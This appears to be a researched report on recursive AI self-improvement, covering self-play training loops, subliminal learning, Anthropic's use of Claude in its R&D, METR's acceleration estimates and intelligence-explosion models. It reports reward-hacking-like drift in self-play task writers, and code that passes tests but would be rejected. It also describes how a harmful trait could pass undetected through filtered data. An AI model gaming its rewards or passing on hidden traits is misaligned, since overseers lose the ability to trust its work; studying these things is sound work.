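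A chain that runs out of useful human-written exercises has to write new ones, and then the questions need checking as well as the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Python interpreter checks both. The model proposes a program and an input. The interpreter runs the program twice, discards it if it crashes or gives different results, and otherwise records the output. The model then practises three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. When the model writes a task, it gets more reward the less often it solves that task, but none if it always or never succeeds.

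After training without any human-written exercises, a coding model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Models with 3 billion and 14 billion weights gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. On tests that resembled the practice tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps.

R-Zero, the challenger-and-solver system from the previous section, has no interpreter to rely on. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers match that label. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *R-Zero* that the performance of a model with 4 billion weights improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply, while that of a model with 0.6 billion peaked after the first. As the questions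 became harder, the share of correct labels, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. Wrong labels don't seem to be the whole explanation. In a second analysis, judged by a Gemini model, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest had not declined by the end of its third round, when only 49% were right.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, examined the questions as a possible cause. They ran R-Zero for ten rounds, and its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten. The share of its questions that were valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five, and the rest had contradictory assumptions, missing conditions or ambiguous terms. Only 28% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid. The filter selects questions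 on which the solver's answers partly disagree, and questions without a proper answer probably produce that disagreement too.

Li and colleagues tested whether the faulty questions did harm by training one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The second model scored 3.4 points higher. The questions had also become repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from round five, but R-Zero, which detects repetition by comparing wording, had split the most common type into 22 groups.

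Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject faulty questions. It also compares each new question with eight others and discards it if any of them is essentially the same task. If a share p of the other questions is of the same type, the new one survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. R-Quest kept its gains for ten rounds and finished at 51.9. It had already reached 51.6 in the first five rounds, so the loop avoided collapse but barely improved after that. It also relied at the start on a much stronger outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the questions used to train the solver to spot faults.

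A reliable answer checker doesn't stop the questions from getting worse. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements, using the proof checker Lean, which accepts only valid proofs. For each statement that the model couldn't yet prove, a second copy wrote an easier, related one for practice. When the second copy was rewarded only for difficulty, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements that were useless as practice. More than 80% of them strung several claims together with "or". So the researchers had a third copy score each practice statement for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the model, which has 7 billion weights, had proved more of the original statements than a model with 671 billion weights could in four tries at each. But the smaller model had practised on these same statements over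 millions of attempts, so it was not necessarily better at mathematics in general. The curve fitted to its progress also levels off, at a solve rate 7% higher than reinforcement learning alone would reach.

Writing and advice have no proof checker, so a model has to judge the answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that a student can learn nothing more from a fixed judge once its answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect. They therefore trained the judge too, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat one written in a single go. The system improved for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with declined after two.

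Other results vary widely. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, peaked within about 50 steps and gained little or nothing after its second round. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, was still improving in round five, averaging 56.6%, up from 50.7% at the start. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to keep a loop like R-Zero's on course by showing the task-writer a few human examples.

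*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these loops stall because they produce more data without giving the student more to learn. It recommends updating the task-writer and the checker whenever the solver improves, giving the model more weights and more time to think as tasks get harder, and having it look for outside material related to its failures. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence for another possible reason, that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mainly strengthens reasoning the base model could already produce.

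These experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. In R-Zero, larger models kept improving for longer before they declined, and in Absolute Zero they improved more. The number of rounds before a small model stalls is therefore a poor guide to when a leading system would.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things from its teacher that no one meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a student on the sequences alone. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers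 that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Their explanation is that if both start from the same weights, changes that bring the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also bring the rest of its behaviour closer. A chain in which each system continues from its predecessor's weights would meet this condition, while a student that starts from fresh random weights should not. In principle, a harmful tendency could pass down such a chain in the same way as a fondness for cats, and filtering offers little protection because a checker that reads the numbers finds nothing wrong with them.

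The 2026 paper questions how general this effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service for customising models works, so the paper concentrates on models whose weights are public. If the paper is right, developers who train all of a student's weights may have less reason to worry about traits passing in this way.

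### Can a closed loop add information?

Better checkers and more varied questions can reduce most of these problems. A more basic objection is that no design can work, because a closed loop can't add information. The objection relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that if nothing else about the world enters a calculation, the result can't contain more information about the world than the original data did. A student that learns only from its teacher's output therefore can't have more information about the world than the teacher had. The earlier version of Zenil's paper concluded that intelligence can't grow in a closed loop.

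The theorem does rule out learning some things without new evidence. If everything a teacher knows is consistent both with a drug being safe and with it damaging the liver, its successors can't work out which is true by reasoning alone, and someone has to test the drug. Likewise, self-play couldn't teach the Go program AlphaGo Zero the habits of human players.

But AlphaGo Zero did become much better at Go. The game's short rules already determine the best moves in every position, so millions of games of self-play added no information by the theorem's measure, which doesn't count how long a calculation takes. In practice, nobody can work out the best move just by looking at the rules, and the program used computation to turn some of their consequences into usable skill.

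In the revised paper, Zenil accepts this distinction and illustrates it with a search, which is like looking for a coin in one of eight closed boxes. The coin's position is already fixed, and stating it takes three bits of information. Opening four boxes has an even chance of revealing the coin, which gives all three bits. If the coin isn't in them, half the possibilities remain, which gives one bit. The average gain is two bits, even though the contents of the boxes never changed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure for such cases called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

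Liu and colleagues note that a model can also set tasks it can't yet solve, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter quickly computes a program's output, but finding an input that produces a given output may take a long search.

In mathematics such a process might continue for a long time. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. One part of the system proposes new theorems by moving through the network from known ones, and another part tries to prove them. They show that if the network is well connected and the prover meets certain assumptions, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the theorems all follow from the axioms. But a system that proves many theorems may still prove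 few interesting ones. Chen and Li also address the tendency of such systems to propose needlessly complicated theorems.

Zenil now accepts that a model can generate nearly all its own training data and still improve, provided that success is judged by something independent, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement. His remaining doubt is about the evaluators. A fixed one, such as the score in a game, defines a limited task, so to become better at nearly everything, a chain would have to improve its evaluators too. The more of them it builds itself, the harder it becomes to tell real progress from growing agreement with its own mistakes. J-Zero shows that a judge can improve along with a student for ten rounds, but its training is based on the assumption that certain answers are better than others. An unfamiliar scientific problem may offer no such starting point, and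 a system would have to work out what to measure, which instruments to build and which experiments could prove it wrong.

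## How much of the work of building AI is already done by AI?

The self-training experiments described so far used small models and very little human help. At the companies that build the leading models, AI systems work alongside people, and their share of the work depends on what is counted. At Anthropic, which has published detailed figures, Claude models write most of the code. In August 2026, they completed about a quarter of the company's research and development (R&D) with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's models also seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, though researchers disagree about how much of that speedup comes from AI.

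### Company records

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. Before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote, and because automatic tools rather than people produced some of the rest. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

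Counting lines of code gives every line equal weight, though a hundred lines that move files around may matter less than one that sets how fast a model learns. An engineer may also have planned, directed and reviewed the work that the count attributes to Claude.

Anthropic also tracked how often Claude Code finished a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days. A Claude model judged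 which sessions had succeeded, and Goel and colleagues' work suggests that such a judge may be lenient towards mistakes like its own. But leniency alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points.

How much AI can do without close direction matters more for a chain of AI systems that each train the next. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. They also quote statements from OpenAI and Google, neither of which gives a figure for AI's share of the work. OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company, including agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

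### How much faster do researchers work?

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the true gain with a standard economic model, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In its simplest form, a researcher's output Y depends on the amount of code, c, and the amount of everything else, e, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

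Y = c^β × e^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, and AI raises c eightfold without helping with anything else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This answer hardly depends on how well code can stand in for other work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers will move time from coding to thinking. The amount of code could then have risen eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time saved raises researchers' output about 2.75 times. If code can largely replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. AI then needs to make each hour of coding only about four times as productive to explain the same eightfold rise, and output rises about 3.1 times.

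A more important question is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. A METR trial in early 2025 randomly chose the tasks on which software developers could use AI. They wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on those tasks as on the others. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 times, the real increase is about 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. Assuming also that AI helps less with the most important code, he gets a gain of between 1.8 and 2.1 times. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, and many of these add little. Overall, Kwa guesses that programming agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

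Researchers' own estimates are higher. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain could mean AI was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The author considered this very unlikely.

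People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used worse models. But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing.

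### Tests with a fixed goal

Controlled tests measure performance directly instead of relying on people's impressions of their own speed. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

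The possible speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so real training runs would not become 52 times as fast. Comparing the models is more informative because both worked on the same code. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it, at least on a task with a clear goal and a reliable checker.

A program can pass every check and still be poor work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems in which software tests decide whether a model has succeeded. In the study, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed.

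In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents something closer to a whole research project. They had to find out how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. Anthropic scored them by how much of the performance gap between the weak and strong models they recovered. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, proposing and testing hypotheses, sharing their findings and designing every experiment themselves. They worked for 800 hours in total, and the compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

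The agents worked far more hours than the two researchers, who together would have worked about 80 hours in an ordinary week. A bigger weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Testing enough ideas against a single score is likely to turn up some that work only under the conditions of the test, and this may have happened here. The researchers had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a way to measure their progress.

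### Tasks that need judgement

AI systems do less well when nobody can write a scoring rule in advance. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Anthropic reports that its models' time horizon grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure with its tasks.

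*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The length of task that models can complete was still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when the researchers asked them to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. That failure supports Zenil's doubt that a chain could improve its own evaluators, at least for current models.

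Anthropic has tested a more everyday kind of judgement, choosing what to try next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026.

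The researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Since researchers don't know in advance which of their choices are bad, the two results together are much less impressive than the 64% alone. The rise between November and April is still meaningful, because all the models faced the same moments.

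Other evidence is mixed too. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### An outside look at Anthropic

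None of these measures shows how much faster a company's models are improving overall. Companies also have an incentive to make their progress look good, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic published its coding figures days after filing to go public. An assessment METR carried out at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 is therefore especially useful.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or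 unreleased models.

The main measurement uses an index that combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were added, so people who see only public releases may miss part of the acceleration. Overall, METR judged the rate to be around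 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so research judgement may have improved more slowly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. According to the report, the company took this evidence out to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence was apparently not decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to conclude from it.

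Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

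The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress the company had before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident that the factor was below two, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

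### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and it led them to shorten their forecasts sharply. In late 2025, when the acceleration began, other factors probably mattered more.

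METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But companies also use compute to test ideas before they put them into a large training run, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate leaves this out. He uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

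If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). But researchers who work twice as fast have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to double its compute for experiments too. Progress then becomes twice as fast, but much of the gain comes from the extra compute, and by Tadepalli's calculation AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

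He doesn't dispute that AI makes the researchers faster. The disagreement is about how to divide the credit when labour and compute increase together, and AI arguably deserves some of the credit for compute that the company bought because of it. Better data on how companies use their computers would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how the company allocates compute, how much R&D AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

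If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If only the methods improve faster than before, they have to do so perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
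2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the first number, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are often unreliable. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times is much lower, partly because it covers only the effect of programming agents in the months up to June. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, the speed-up of its researchers would also be smaller than Cotra calculates.

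### What people still do

People at Anthropic still decide which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, but they usually no longer need to tell Claude how to solve a problem. They also review its code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than they can read it. A Claude model now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website before they reached users.

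Anthropic describes a progression that started with chatbots, which wrote short pieces of code that people copied into their own programs. Agents that could write and edit whole files came next, and today's agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for a later stage in which agents would build and train models on their own.

By May 2026, Claude was already writing most of the code for training its successor, but writing code is only part of the work. In August, AI was doing 26% of the work with only high-level supervision. That share had grown by about five percentage points a month since March, and at the same rate it would pass 50% early in 2027. Growth could slow because companies probably hand over the easiest work first, or speed up because each better model can do work that the last one couldn't.

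Even then, people might choose which problems to work on. Anthropic argues that this need not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at such work. METR found that models could not design a single useful test, which for now supports Salvaggio's doubt that success at checkable tasks carries over to research judgement. However, models have become better at choosing the next step in a research session, which is early evidence for Anthropic's view.

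## Would progress speed up or fade once AI does the research?

If AI systems took over all AI research, better systems would do more research, but each further improvement would be harder to find than the last. In most published estimates, the first effect is slightly stronger, in which case progress would keep accelerating. But most of their ranges also include the opposite outcome, and they use data from years when developers' compute was growing fast.

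### The standard model

Economists have a simple model of how research produces progress, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. One quantity, A, is the quality of AI software. If better methods let a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. The other quantity, E, is the amount of research labour. In the model, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, so raising A from 2 to 4 takes twice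 as long as raising it from 1 to 2.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire, but once AI does it, better software increases E directly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a working day's worth of research. If AI were as good as human experts and needed no more computation than it does now, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A software improvement that halved the computation each of them needs would double that number to 40 million, so E would be proportional to A.

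Other improvements make AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains also raise E in proportion to A, but admit that the assumption is questionable.

Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. With r = 2, doubling total research makes software, and therefore the AI workforce, four times as good. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, which the larger workforce does in half the time. With r = 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41%, and the next doubling of total research takes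 41% longer.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) to argue that software improvements could keep progress accelerating even if developers' hardware stayed the same. They put r between 1 and 4.

### How fast would progress change?

Chan and colleagues work out what the model implies, using estimates for three fields of AI by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Averaging across the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency from software alone. Progress becomes ten times as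 fast after between eight and nine doublings, and nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

By the same arithmetic, progress fades if r is below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate of r = 0.83 for computer chess. If β stays at 1.01, each doubling then takes about 13% longer than the one before.

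| Doubling of software quality | Months with r = 1.4 | Months with r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| All nine together | 17 | 68 |

An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a lot of progress. Even the fading chain improves its software 512-fold in less than six years.

The 17-month estimate depends on the sizes of the two exponents as well as their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent alone. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump from adding millions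 of AI researchers.

The model also breaks down if it runs for too long. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects that to happen. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

### How good are the estimates of r?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast research effort grew with how fast software improved. They measured effort by the number of published papers in each field, and software quality by how much less compute a model needed to reach the same performance. For language models, their central estimate was 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning was the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

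They also estimated research effort from OpenAI's staff and compute. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting the two by their rough shares of research spending gives 1.66 doublings of research input a year. Software quality doubled about 1.59 times a year, which makes r about 0.96. For language models, measuring effort by one company's resources instead of by papers changes the answer from clear acceleration to slight fading.

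The most serious problem is that compute grew alongside software in all of these data. Some of what looks like better software may be progress that only larger computers made possible. Tom Davidson argues that each increase in hardware gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries, because nobody had yet looked for methods that work at that scale. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would not get these new sets of easy discoveries. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

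This effect could be very large. Tadepalli cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. Gundlach's team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed only about 2.6, or 9% a year. If compute stopped growing, software progress could still exceed 9% a year, because researchers could look for methods suited to today's scale, but nobody knows how many are left to find.

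Experiments also need compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute for experiments stayed fixed while AI labour grew, a simple adjustment would divide all their estimates of r by three, putting every one below 1. Chan and colleagues do not account for this constraint in their 17-month figure, although it may matter more than the exact value of r.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Counting only the leading companies ignores university researchers whose ideas those companies use. Research effort at universities has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better reinforcement learning and tools. The model may also undervalue greater intelligence, since many mediocre researchers may never make a discovery that one exceptional researcher would.

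Economists have tested the model mostly in settings where research effort and its results grow by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that multiplies within months goes far beyond those settings. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments rather than more statistical analysis of old data. One experiment would randomly assign researchers different amounts of compute and compare how much they discover. The existing estimates make an acceleration plausible, but they are too weak to show that it is more likely than not.

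### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

A company that makes its AI ten times cheaper to run can run ten times as many copies for the same money, but if the AI can't choose a promising research project, the extra copies can't either. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change little. Ord says that models of AI progress based on these efficiency gains describe an "efficiency explosion". He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But this lower bound assumes that AI can already do the whole job of a researcher.

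Tadepalli drops that assumption in his model. He divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

For research to keep speeding up, AI must both learn to do more tasks and become cheaper to run. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and research needs every task in a fixed proportion. If all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%, those tasks get ten times as much attention. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however cheap AI becomes. If instead AI learns to do more and more tasks but never becomes cheaper to run, the company gets a fixed number of AI researchers, and their progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

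An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both counts. To estimate the return on efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff. Efficiency has recently doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. He then uses the time that skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.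 This gives a return on capability of 3.45, which is well above 1.

That figure may be too high. It depends heavily on how much research time goes into long tasks, and only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while real research often has neither. Models' failure to design useful tests suggests some short tasks may be harder to automate than their length implies. Still, the central estimate would have to be more than three times too high before capability became the obstacle.

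Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values to account for the uncertainty. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, producing an explosion. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

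The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements would help. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

The model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Two other gaps could make an explosion look harder. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. And if AI became much better than people at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency.

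### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins when AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute.

Their method follows an improvement around the loop and multiplies the strength of each link. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, a 1% gain in capabilities adds 1.5% to research effort, and 1% more effort eventually improves software by 1.2%. The original 1% therefore leads to a further improvement of 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.9%. Each round brings slightly less than the one before, so the acceleration fades. A single weak link can cause this even if the others are strong.

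Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the feedback to sustain itself. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since programming agents appeared. At that rate, productivity doubles in about eight points rather than the five it would take at 15%.

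They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict them. A company can speed up by using AI to help its researchers and buying more compute, even if the feedback would fade without the extra compute.

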